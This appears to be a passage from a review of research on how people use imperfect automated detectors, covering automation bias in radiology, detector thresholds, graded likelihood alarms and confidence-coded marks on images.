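*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in experienced readers using a better detector. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first examined 60 mammogram cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with a commercial system while cameras tracked their eyes.

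The researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the AI was wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

False marks had no such effect. In the 14 healthy cases with false marks, median specificity, the share that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three outlines on a normal mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area in it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Because the outlines came with scores, they were not purely binary marks. But areas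 scoring below 10 had no outline or number, so readers could not tell an area that scored just under 10 from one where the AI found nothing.

The missing marks probably don't explain all of the fall from 71 to 39%. If readers had become less willing to recall patients in general in the second session, that would tend to cause both this fall and the rise in specificity. They had plenty of room for such a shift, because without AI they had wanted to recall 79% of the 14 healthy cases (a specificity of 21%). No comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so the experiment cannot separate this shift from the effect of the missing marks.

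The eye movements suggest that the AI affected the search only slightly. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated. The readers had little experience of working with AI, and it is not obvious whether more experience would make them trust the absence of a mark less or more.

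People differ greatly in how far they follow marks. In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, the detector missed 12 lesions and drew no boxes at all on those images. One radiologist found 67% of these lesions without boxes but only 17% with them. The other two improved, from 58 to 67% and from 42 to 58%. The first radiologist also accepted 8 of the 12 false boxes on healthy images, while the other two accepted one each. Averaging the three would give a moderate loss on unmarked lesions, which none of them had. With 12 lesions, a difference of one or two answers means little, but a fall from eight lesions found to two is hard to dismiss as chance.

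Four current commercial systems did not consistently improve radiologists' accuracy, even in ordinary patients. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested them on chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, and EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises the results. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read every case without AI and with each system, with 14 days between readings. For lung nodules and for fluid around the lungs, some pairings of radiologist and system were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. With AI, three radiologists were 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, and four were more confident.

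False positives caused the harm in this test, whereas the breast screening readers had been good at dismissing them. This may be partly because consecutive patients include many more healthy images, where a detector can make false detections, than a test set in which two thirds of the cases are cancers. The result applies to whole products, whose displays may differ in more than their marks, so it does not isolate the effect of a box.

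### A wrong verdict with and without a box

A box shows the radiologist what to check, so a false alarm, such as a box around a nipple shadow, should be easy to dismiss. If the detector only labels the image abnormal, the radiologist has to guess what it found. Bernstein and colleagues tested this idea with 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. For each X-ray, radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

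The radiologists read the images four times, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the others, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of the image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. The radiologists believed that the results came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 90 wrong. Two of these sessions used only the word. The radiologists understood that the hospital would keep the AI's results in one of them and delete the results in the other. In the last session, the results would be kept, and each "abnormal" image also had a box around the suspicious region.

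| Condition | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Word only, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Word only, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Word and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results from the detector greatly increased errors in every format. The box reduced the share of missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, which was statistically significant. It had a smaller, non-significant effect on false positives, although it should have helped most there by exposing the detector's mistake.

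The reduction in missed cancers is puzzling because the AI had called those images normal, so they had no boxes and looked the same in the session with boxes as in the others. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the abnormal images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more for the supposedly normal ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice or memory could also explain the reduction.

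The sample was also very small. Only five radiologists were included in the analysis, because a sixth had realized the cover story was false. The AI wrongly cleared four cancers, so the five readers made 20 decisions on them per condition, and the apparent benefit of the box is a difference of two or three decisions. The evidence is firmer for the cancers the AI correctly flagged. Radiologists referred significantly more of these for CT when they had a box than when they had only the word.

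### What raising or lowering the threshold trades

Lowering a detector's threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked, so observers can make fewer mistakes about them, but it also produces more false marks. The number of false marks rises steeply in the earlier example, where a detector with a d′ of 2.56 searches 10,000 locations, 100 of which hold a target. The last column of the table assumes that the observer spends two seconds on each mark.

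| Threshold | Targets marked | False marks | Share of marks that are right | Targets left unmarked | Time to check all marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (high) | 59 | 98 | 38% | 41 | 5 minutes |
| 1.28 (middle) | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 | 36 minutes |
| 0.5 (low) | 98 | 3,050 | 3% | 2 | 105 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle draws the observer's attention to 31 more targets and adds half an hour of work. Lowering it from middle to low adds only eight more targets and takes over an hour more. The extra hour may be justified when the observer is looking for missile sites, but it would not be for fast-food restaurants.

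Observers will not learn from experience alone how many targets the detector leaves unmarked. Even at the high threshold, where it fails to mark 41 of the 100 targets, 99.6% of the unmarked places are empty. An observer who spot-checked 100 of them would most likely find nothing and conclude that the detector could be trusted. At the low threshold the figure is 99.97%. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked but gives observers even less reason to look for them. The students Manzey and colleagues tested likewise checked less when the absence of an alarm was more reliable.

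Extra marks also take up time that readers could spend searching the rest of the image. AuntMinnie reports that in the breast screening experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Part of the difference may come from the images, since a breast with many suspicious features would take longer to read even without marks.

The researchers concluded from the experiment that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but should not increase the number of marks. These aims conflict for a given detector, because lowering the threshold reduces misses only by adding marks. The system in the experiment already showed every region that scored 10 or more out of 100. Achieving both aims requires a detector that better distinguishes cancers from healthy tissue.

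Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied missed abnormalities and false marks separately in an earlier experiment, *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*. Seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with marks from four simulated detectors, which marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did better with the best detector than they did unaided, and worse with the poorest. Changing the threshold could not turn the poorest detector into the best, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and the poorest detector made more of both.

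Among seven commercial chest X-ray systems that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes, sensitivity ranged from 21 to 78% and specificity from 59 to 98%. Boxes and blank areas look the same however accurate the system is. Observers who change products therefore need to know the new system's rates of missed targets and false marks on images like their own. Showing marks only on request would let observers search first, but they would still need those rates to decide how much to trust a blank area.

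## Likelihood alarms: warnings in several grades

Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more targets produces many more marks, all of which look equally urgent. A likelihood alarm keeps the low threshold and adds a higher one. Scores between the two produce a "warning" that a target may be present, and scores above the higher one produce an "alarm". Below both, the system stays silent or shows a green light. A third threshold can split the warnings into two grades, or divide the scores below the low threshold into "safe" and "possibly safe".

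Likelihood alarms usually grade a whole image or event instead of a place within it. Much of the evidence comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits, where people were also doing other work.

### One hundred alerts in two grades

Suppose the detector from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 2.56, gives each whole image one score, and 5% of images contain a target. A threshold of 1.28 produces 100 alerts in 714 images, and 32 of those alerts are correct. A second threshold at 2.33 divides the alerts into two grades.

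| Grade | Images | Images with a target | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Warning | 72 | 11 | 15% |
| Silence | 614 | 4 | 0.6% |

With a binary alarm, the observer sees 100 identical alerts, each with a 32% chance of being right. With two grades, the observer can spend less time on the warnings than on the alarms. If each alarm takes 20 seconds and each warning 5, the whole set takes about 15 minutes, compared with 33 minutes at 20 seconds for every alert. A single threshold at 2.33 would save even more time, but the observer would get no prompt for 11 of the 32 targets. The low-grade warning still marks those 11 as less urgent, which helps only if observers look at the warnings.

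These percentages depend on prevalence, as they do for boxes. An alarm here has a likelihood ratio of about 60, and a warning about 3.4. In an experiment where 30% of images contain a target, the alarm would be right 96% of the time and the warning 60%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, closer to what Caruso and colleagues report for cancer screening and airport baggage checks, the alarm would be right 23% of the time and the warning less than 2%. Designers therefore need to choose each grade's threshold and wording for the prevalence that observers will face at work.

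### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding promptly when it sounds, and reliance means continuing other work while it is silent. Lowering the alarm's threshold tends to weaken compliance, because more alarms are false, and to strengthen reliance, because the alarm misses fewer events.

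Using several grades could protect compliance by reserving the top grade for cases that are usually real. It may also change what people count as a mistake. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk argue that an alarm looks like an error when there is no target, whereas a warning means only that there might be one, so finding no target does not prove the system wrong.

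Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested colour and speech versions on people who also had to steer a cursor in a tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe report that the graded alerts improved performance on the alerted task when the tracking was difficult, but made no difference to the tracking. The experiment had only four participants, so it demonstrated the idea more than it tested it. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a likelihood alarm responded to fewer alerts overall, but to more of the true ones and fewer of the false ones, most clearly when workload was high.

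### Obeying alarms and checking warnings

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin examined this behaviour more closely in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues had used. Sixty people did subtractions to order chemicals while an alarm system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. For every 100 containers, the binary version raised 68 alarms, 29 of them correct. The graded version gave the same 68 alerts but divided them into 16 alarms (14 correct) and 52 warnings (15 correct).

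Half the participants had only the alerts to base their decisions on. Wiczorek and colleagues report that, in this half, people with the binary system obeyed about 70% of its alarms. People with the graded system obeyed 99% of its alarms and 31% of its warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Grades therefore didn't eliminate the cry wolf effect. People with the graded system ignored more alerts, but mostly those most likely to be false, and they made fewer wrong decisions.

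The other half could click to see a container's raw data, which always showed whether the system was right. They checked 92% of the binary system's alarms and the same share of the graded system's warnings, but only 37% of the graded system's alarms. They obeyed the other 63% without checking, accepting that about one in eight would be false. When people could check, they made far fewer wrong decisions, and the number no longer differed between the two systems. People using the graded system still completed more orders, probably because they spent less time checking.

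An observer who can inspect an image is in a similar position to the second group, so grades may mainly save time rather than improve accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the raw data in the simulation took one click to open and left no doubt, while a faint shape in an X-ray can remain ambiguous after a long look.

### Three grades, four grades and the return to two

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared the binary and three-grade systems with a four-grade system (counting the green light). The 44 students who took part could not check the containers. All three systems gave the same 68 alerts per 100 containers. Before the main test, the students practised with feedback and learned how often each kind of alert was right.

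| System | Message about the product's weight | Alerts | Real faults among them | Alerts people obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | "too high" | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three grades | "too high" | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four grades | "too high" | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | "potentially too high" | 34 | 6 | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three grades than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not reliably change, although misses are usually the more serious error in safety work.

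The students with four grades obeyed just one of the 34 weakest warnings, treating them almost like a green light, but they obeyed most of the other alerts. In effect, they used the four grades as if there were only two. Wiczorek and colleagues recognised that the improvement might therefore have come from a stricter threshold rather than the additional grade.

A follow-up with 60 students tested this possibility. It added a second binary alarm, with its threshold at the point where the four-grade system separated its two kinds of warning. About 69% of this stricter alarm's alerts were right, compared with 43% for the lenient one. Everyone who used the stricter alarm made the same number of errors, evidently by obeying every alarm and never acting without one. They missed only the faults that it did not flag, about 7 in 30. Users of every other system missed more faults, even though the stricter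 alarm flagged fewer faults than the other systems.

The four-grade system came second and gave significantly better sensitivity than the lenient binary alarm, while the three-grade system did not. Of the 14 people who used the four-grade system, 10 ignored at least 90% of the weakest warnings.

Collapsing the grades made sense in this task because participants could only repair a container or leave it alone. Both errors carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to leave any container that was more likely sound than faulty. Someone who followed this policy would have made about 18 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the three-grade system, the four-grade system or the stricter alarm, and 30 with the lenient alarm, where the policy meant ignoring every alert. The stricter alarm made the best policy easier to follow than the graded systems did.

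The number of useful grades therefore depends on what the observer can do. Two grades are enough when the only choices are to act or not to act. A third is useful when the observer can also check, and the participants who could check treated alarms, warnings and silences differently. For example, an imagery analyst might study one scene at full magnification, glance over another and skip a third. A fourth grade would be useful only if it led to another action, such as asking a colleague to look.

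Adding grades also appears to bring diminishing returns. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five grades with 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five grades than with three, but five were no better than four, and the researchers recommended four. However, the study did not test a stricter binary alarm, so the extra grades may have helped only by providing a better-placed threshold.

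When targets are rare and misses are serious, an observer who treats warnings as no alarm defeats the purpose of the low threshold. In the worked example, this observer misses 11 of the 32 targets that the detector found. A strict binary alarm would miss the same 11, but there would be no record of a warning. The Berlin researchers doubted that many developers would choose a strict alarm, because developers could be held responsible for events it failed to report, and saw four grades as a compromise.

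### When grades did not help

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third warning grade in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A binary alert announced a "conflict". The graded version added a middle level for aircraft that would pass at about three or four miles, signalled by an amber border or the spoken word "traffic".

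In the first experiment, tracking errors were about 7% larger with graded alerts than with binary ones. With graded alerts, pilots also responded to conflicts more slowly when the tracking was difficult, but faster when it was easy. In the second experiment, graded alerts made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when the tracking was difficult.

One reason may be that pilots had an extra message to interpret, yet the top grade was hardly more trustworthy than an ordinary alert. In the first experiment, the binary alert was right in 36 of 46 cases (78%) and the top grade in 30 of 37 (81%). In the second, the binary alert was right in 42 of 58 cases (72%) and the top grade in 30 of 42 (71%). In the Berlin plant, by contrast, separating the warnings raised the share of correct alarms from 43 to 88%. The value of an extra grade depends on how well it separates reliable alerts from unreliable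 ones, which designers can calculate before they test a display.

The pilots' results are also evidence against setting a strict threshold everywhere. In the first experiment, the binary system made equal numbers of false alerts and misses. In the second, a lower threshold produced four false alerts for every miss. Yet the new group of pilots detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.4 compared with 1.9, and tracked more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. But about 70% of the alerts were still right, so these pilots had less reason to ignore them than the Berlin students, whose binary alarm was right 43% of the time.

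Colcombe's dissertation covers four experiments, including some in which people had to hold information in memory while they watched for conflicts. Colcombe concludes that higher false alarm rates worsened performance on the other tasks, and that graded alerts did not make up for this.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that people with graded alarms did no better than people with binary ones when checking was made more burdensome. Changing the proportions of the different alerts did not affect performance either. The first result is unexpected if grades help by reducing the number of checks, because they should then be most useful when each check is burdensome. One possible explanation is that people with binary alarms also check less in those conditions, which leaves fewer checks for the grades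 to save. Designers therefore cannot assume that grades will save time where inspection is slow, as it often is with large satellite scenes.

### Graded alerts for images

Searching for rare targets seems the most natural use for low-grade warnings. Rieger, Marx and Manzey (2025) tested a likelihood system in a search task where few images contained a target and people used the mouse to uncover parts of the image. The system raised the hit rate without producing more false alarms.

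Grades had the opposite effect with one reliable detector. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or a gun. Graduate students had nine seconds to judge each X-ray image. They worked with three formats in turn, for 100 images each:

- a binary alert, "Danger" or "Safe"
- a likelihood alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe"
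- an automated decision, which hid the images that the system judged safe and left the person to recheck the rest

The system was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Only 18 of the 21 recruits provided usable data, so each group had six people.

With binary alerts, participants' sensitivity (d′) rose with the system's reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 to 2.8, and was higher than the system's own at each level. With graded alerts, sensitivity peaked in the 80% group. In the 90% group it was only 1.87, well below the 2.56 that participants could have reached by copying the system. The two formats differed significantly only in the 90% group.

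Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion while adding little useful information. But at 90% reliability, only about 16 images in 100 had an ambiguous message, and five of those 16 contained a forbidden item. People who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed on the other 16 images would have had a d′ of about 2.4. To fall to 1.87, they would have had to be wrong on about 85% of the ambiguous images. More likely, they also overruled some of the confident messages. Perhaps the ambiguous messages on some images made them trust the system less on others. The finding comes from only six people, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on that explanation.

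Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable systems and binary alerts or automated decisions for more reliable ones. The recommendation for graded alerts has weak support, because they did not differ significantly from binary alerts at 70 or 80% reliability. Zhou bases it mainly on interviews, in which people who used the 70% system wanted more information, and on trust ratings, most of which did not differ significantly either.

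Participants in the 90% reliability group rated the automated decision highest, even though such a system would hide about 3 of every 30 forbidden items from the screener. At 70% reliability it would hide 9, which participants found unacceptable. Zhou did not compare the automated decision with the other formats on sensitivity, because hiding images changes the task.

### "Present", "likely" or nothing at all

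The wording of an alert can affect observers even when the underlying information is the same. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people without medical training to search mammograms for a pasted cancer. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained one. Four groups saw different messages beside the images, where they neither covered the breast tissue nor drew the eyes to a particular spot.

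| Group | When the system suspected a cancer | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | no message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | no message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The simulated system flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. A flag was therefore right only 18% of the time, whether it was worded "present" or "likely". The experiment tested the effect of confident wording rather than of graded warnings, because a real likelihood alarm would have used "likely" for weaker scores and "present" for stronger ones.

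The first group missed the fewest cancers overall, and the groups did not differ in false alarms. Patterson and Kunar therefore recommend testing definite messages that appear only when the system suspects a cancer. The definite message improved people's sensitivity, although they also relied more heavily on "present" than on "likely", with a wider gap between their misses on flagged and unflagged cancers. The second group missed more cancers with a "likely" message than without one, but Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, and it did not recur in the fourth group.

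Reassurance had a clearer effect. People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. They were less willing to report a cancer after "absent" or "not likely" than after no message. Yet 10 of the 190 images that the system did not flag contained a cancer. The message "Cancer Absent" gave people the same evidence as no message, but more encouragement to stop looking.

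This matters for likelihood alarms because many of them give the lowest grade its own label, such as "target unlikely" or a green light. Leaving the lowest grade blank may be safer when observers are supposed to search every image. The experiment had no group without messages, so we can't tell whether any of the four formats was better than no help. Its 10% prevalence was also far higher than in breast screening.

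### What an alert for the whole image leaves out

An alert for a whole image tells the observer to look harder, but not where. This is a small loss with a baggage image that a screener can search in a few seconds, and a large one with a satellite scene. If an alarm is right 75% of the time and the scene has 100 places where a target could be, the average chance at each place is still below 1%. Observers may search the whole scene and overlook the target, or find a harmless object and assume that it caused the alarm. This may be why the radiologists tested by Bernstein and colleagues acted on more of the correctly flagged cancers when a box accompanied the word. (Zhou's display avoided the problem by also drawing a red rectangle around each item that the system detected.)

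Leaving out the location does not prevent automation bias either. Patterson and Kunar thought people might depend less on the system if no conspicuous mark on the tissue captured their attention. But their participants still missed more cancers when the system failed to flag them, and reported more cancers that weren't there when it raised a false alert.

A single alert for a whole scene also becomes less accurate as the scene gets larger. Its grade usually comes from the highest score anywhere in the scene, and a larger scene has more places that could score high by chance. Suppose the example detector applies its alarm threshold of 2.33 to each of 100 separate places. About 1% of empty places exceed that threshold, but if errors at different places are independent, 63% of empty scenes will set off an alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of empty scenes, the designer would have to raise the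 threshold to about 3.7, where the detector catches only 12% of targets.

Accepting a false alarm in 10% of empty scenes would raise the share of targets caught to about 30%. For the same error rates, the designer could instead divide the scene into ten tiles and give each its own alert, showing the observer which tenth of the scene to search first.

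## Marks that carry the detector's confidence

An alert for one tile of a scene narrows the search, but the observer still has to find the suspicious spot within the tile. A confidence-coded marker shows the spot's position, as a box does, and also how confident the detector is, so the observer can tell a score of 0.95 from one of 0.55.

Readers often dismiss correct marks, which is one reason to show the detector's confidence in each mark. Nishikawa and colleagues found in 2012 that radiologists responded to a detector's correct prompts only 30% of the time. In *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks*, Ridley reports that researchers from New York proposed two grades of mark at a radiology conference in 2005, so that readers would know which prompts the detector had rated most suspicious before dismissing them.

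### Numbers, colours and lines

Printing the score beside the mark is the most exact method. Observers can read "95" without a legend, but they have to look straight at it, so numbers are little help in choosing which part of a large image to examine next. In a port scene with forty marks, observers also have forty numbers to read.

Colour is visible at a glance. To show confidence, a designer can change a mark's hue, for example from blue to red, or keep one hue and change its saturation, for example from grey to vivid turquoise. Saturation has a natural order, since more colour suggests more of something, but observers have to learn whether red means "probably a target" or "probably a mistake". How well either works depends on the background. A red outline stands out on a grey X-ray but may disappear against red soil. Some observers also cannot tell certain hues apart.

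Thicker or unbroken lines can also stand for higher scores. They work on coloured images and for colour-blind observers, but people can reliably distinguish only a few thicknesses. A thick outline also hides more of the target's surroundings and crowds its edges, so the highest-scoring detections become the hardest to inspect. Varying the line's colour instead avoids this problem.

The designer must also choose between grading every location and grading only those above a threshold. Adding faint marks for weaker candidates would cover some of the targets that boxes miss, but would add as many false marks as lowering the box threshold. Marking all 10,000 locations in the earlier example would cover every target, but would also mark every empty location.

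### Graded rings around coloured dots

When Kneusel and Mozer tested graded shading on satellite images, they knew of only one other comparison of graded and all-or-nothing cues in visual search, a set of laboratory experiments by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2016). Those experiments used separate marks to show the grades and left the image unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a simulation to find out how much graded marks could improve on binary ones. Each simulated display had six items, at most one of them a target. The program gave every item two random values, one for its visible colour and one for a simulated detector's score, and both tended to be higher for a target. In the graded version, it added the two values for each item. In the binary version, it first replaced the detector's value with zero if it was below a threshold and with a fixed amount if it was above. In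 both versions, it reported a target whenever the largest of the six sums exceeded a cut-off. The researchers ran 10,000 displays for each condition and varied the cut-off to trace the ROC curves. The graded version's curve lay above the binary one at all three signal strengths shown.

The human version of the task used six patches of 200 small dots arranged in a circle. Dots in a target patch tended toward red and dots in the others toward blue-green, but the colours overlapped. The best possible observer would have had a d′ of 2.5 for each patch. The simulated detector also had a d′ of 2.5, and its scores were independent of the colours, so the scores and the colours each held information that the other lacked.

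Observers clicked on the patch that looked most like a target and rated, on a six-point scale, how sure they were that it was one. In the first experiment, 15 people completed 150 trials with each display, and half the trials contained a target. The researchers excluded one person who had reported a target on more than 99% of trials. The binary display put a grey ring around patches that scored above the threshold, which included 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. The graded display put a turquoise ring around all six patches, with a more vivid colour for higher scores.

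People were more accurate with graded rings than with binary ones, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, and took no longer. They were more accurate with graded rings and coloured dots together than with either alone, so they were combining the two sources instead of copying the detector.

The second experiment tested whether graded marks would keep their advantage when targets were rare. Twelve people searched for a target that was present in either 50% or 10% of trials. The researchers also tried two thresholds for the binary marks, because binary marks with a better-placed threshold might have worked as well as graded ones. The lenient threshold marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches, and the strict one marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches.

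The graded rings' advantage was weaker this time. They were reliably better than the lenient binary rings and than the average of the two binary formats, but not significantly better than the strict rings alone. There was no sign that the advantage depended on prevalence. The usual effect of rarity appeared with every format, including graded rings. People missed more targets and made fewer false alarms when only 10% of trials contained a target.

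Observers did about as well with the lenient binary threshold as with the strict one, although the strict threshold's rings were correct much more often. The researchers calculated that, at 10% prevalence, about 34% of lenient marks and 64% of strict ones would be correct. That calculation assumes at most one false mark per trial, but each display had at least five patches without a target. Counting all of them lowers the shares to about 7% and 21%. Twelve observers are too few to rule out a moderate difference in performance between the two thresholds.

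### Is it enough to grade the strongest candidates?

The third experiment asked where the benefit came from. Grades might help observers compare likely targets, or they might help them rule out unlikely patches. Fifteen new observers worked without help and with three kinds of coloured asterisk beside the patches:

- a binary asterisk, blue above the threshold and white below it
- a fully graded asterisk on every patch, from black for unlikely to blue for likely
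- a graded asterisk on patches above the threshold, with plain white asterisks on the rest

Both graded versions were better than the binary one. Full grading did slightly better than grading above the threshold, but the difference in area under the curve was about 1% and not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that detecting a difference of that size would take about twice as many people or trials.

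Grading only the strongest candidates is useful for wide images because it avoids covering the scene with faint marks. But it doesn't help observers find unmarked targets, and this experiment was unlikely to show that drawback. With only six patches, an observer can easily inspect the ones without a coloured asterisk. In an image with 10,000 possible locations, an observer may never look at most of them.

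Cunningham and colleagues call the gains modest and warn that graded marks will not by themselves make detectors clearly valuable in clinics. The theory also suggests that the gains should be small. If each source has a d′ of 2.5, exact scores could raise the best observer's d′ for a patch to 3.54, and binary rings could raise it to about 3.26 by Meyer and Kuchar's formula. Binary rings could therefore provide nearly three quarters of the possible benefit, and grades could add only the rest.

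Even so, these observers used the grades, while Bartlett and McCarley's participants apparently did not use their numerical ratings. Colour may take less effort to interpret than a number such as 2.14. Seeing the six marks together may also have helped, because people could tell which was strongest without knowing what each shade meant, whereas a single rating has nothing beside it for comparison. The experiments differed in both respects, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Choosing among marks in a satellite scene is more like the task with six marks than the one with a single rating.

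### When the grades add little

Results from other search experiments are less favourable. St. John and Manes (2002) compared binary cues with cues that graded areas by how likely they were to contain a target. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, reports that the graded cues helped only when they were reliable and that they made people's search paths more complicated. Observers who go from the most likely area to the next most likely may find targets sooner, but will have more trouble remembering which areas they have not searched than those who sweep from left to right.

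*A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems* (Sabo and Sarno, 2024) tested marks on images imitating breast tomosynthesis, a scan that produces a stack of thin slices. Fifty students looked for a letter T among Ls scattered over 13 layers. One group had no help. The others had circles around likely targets, circles with probability estimates, a single rating for the whole set, or graded marks that appeared only on request.

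The groups whose circles were always visible had a hit rate 39% higher on average and responded 16.6 seconds faster than the other three groups. Neither the overall rating nor the marks on request gave a significant improvement over no help. Sabo and Sarno report the benefit of plain and graded circles together, so their figures do not show what the probability estimates contributed. The students had 13 layers to search, so knowing where to look may have helped so much that it hid any smaller benefit of knowing the probability, especially with only about ten students per group.

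Observers might also develop less skill of their own if an aid gives them too many answers, or none on difficult cases. Swanson tested this with 115 students who had to decide whether one of five irregular shapes, presented as cells, was abnormal. The aid gave a message about the whole image and did not mark individual shapes. A binary aid labelled every image "normal" or "abnormal" and was right on 84% of trials. Three graded aids with the same d′ of 2 gave no answer when the evidence was weak. The most cautious gave an answer on only 47% of trials, but 96% of those answers were right.

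Students with any of the aids did better than those without. They did slightly better with the graded aids than with the binary aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. How often the graded aids withheld an answer made no reliable difference. Swanson removed the aids for the last 50 trials. Students who had used them did no worse than those who had worked alone throughout, and the type of aid made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about short-term training, but 150 trials with an aid are a poor guide to the effects of years of professional use.

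### A box holds two uncertainties

All these experiments graded only how likely a target was. A bounding box also shows the estimated position of an object's edges. A detector may have low class uncertainty but high location uncertainty, as when it identifies a ship in a harbour with high confidence but cannot reliably separate the hull from the wake. The reverse can also happen, as when it outlines a vehicle precisely but cannot distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry.

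Most displays show only a class score, which does not measure how accurately the box's edges are placed. Analysts may still read "ship, 98%" as confidence in the whole box, edges included. This misreading matters little to an analyst who only needs to notice the ship, but it matters more to one who measures the ship's length to identify its type or corrects boxes that will be used to train another detector.

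In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display of location uncertainty with 120 online workers. Each person reviewed boxes that a detector had drawn on 15 street scenes, moving or resizing them to fit the cars, pedestrians and other objects. The class labels were already fixed. Half the participants saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders ranging from blue, for low uncertainty about the box's position, to red, for high uncertainty.

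The detector estimated the uncertainty of each box's top, bottom, left and right edges separately. The program adjusted these estimates using known errors, divided them by the size of the box so that near and distant cars were comparable, and averaged the four to set the box's colour. A box with three good edges and one very doubtful one can therefore have the same colour as a box with four slightly doubtful ones, so the colour does not show which edge needs work. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest colouring each edge separately in future.

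They measured quality by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100%. They compared each box with a correct one, having redrawn the correct boxes for all 97 images in the experiment. The detector's own boxes scored 86.9% on average. People who saw ordinary borders raised this to 88.28%, and people who saw coloured borders raised it to 88.98%. The people who saw coloured borders also worked faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image instead of 26.69.

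The gain in quality is small in absolute terms. For a box 100 pixels wide whose only error was a sideways shift, the two averages would correspond to shifts of about 6.2 and 5.8 pixels. The gain also weakened in some of the statistical checks. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the colours had no effect. The first row uses a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

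| Analysis | Overlap with colours | Time with colours |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of the groups | +0.70 points (p = 0.015) | −1.93 s (p = 0.045) |
| Allowing for repeated measurements of each person, two-sided | +0.70 points (p = 0.030) | −1.93 s (p = 0.086) |
| Also adjusting for the quality of the detector's boxes | +0.40 points (p = 0.136) | – |
| Medium and difficult images only, two-sided | +0.87 points (p = 0.008) | −2.37 s (p = 0.042) |
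| Medium and difficult images, adjusted for the detector's boxes | +0.55 points (p = 0.040) | – |

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues think the adjustment weakened the overall effect because the colours helped little on easy images. Chance may also have contributed. Each person saw a random selection of the images, and if the group with colours happened to receive better initial boxes, the unadjusted comparison would overstate the benefit. The evidence is stronger for the harder images, where the effect on quality remained after the adjustment.

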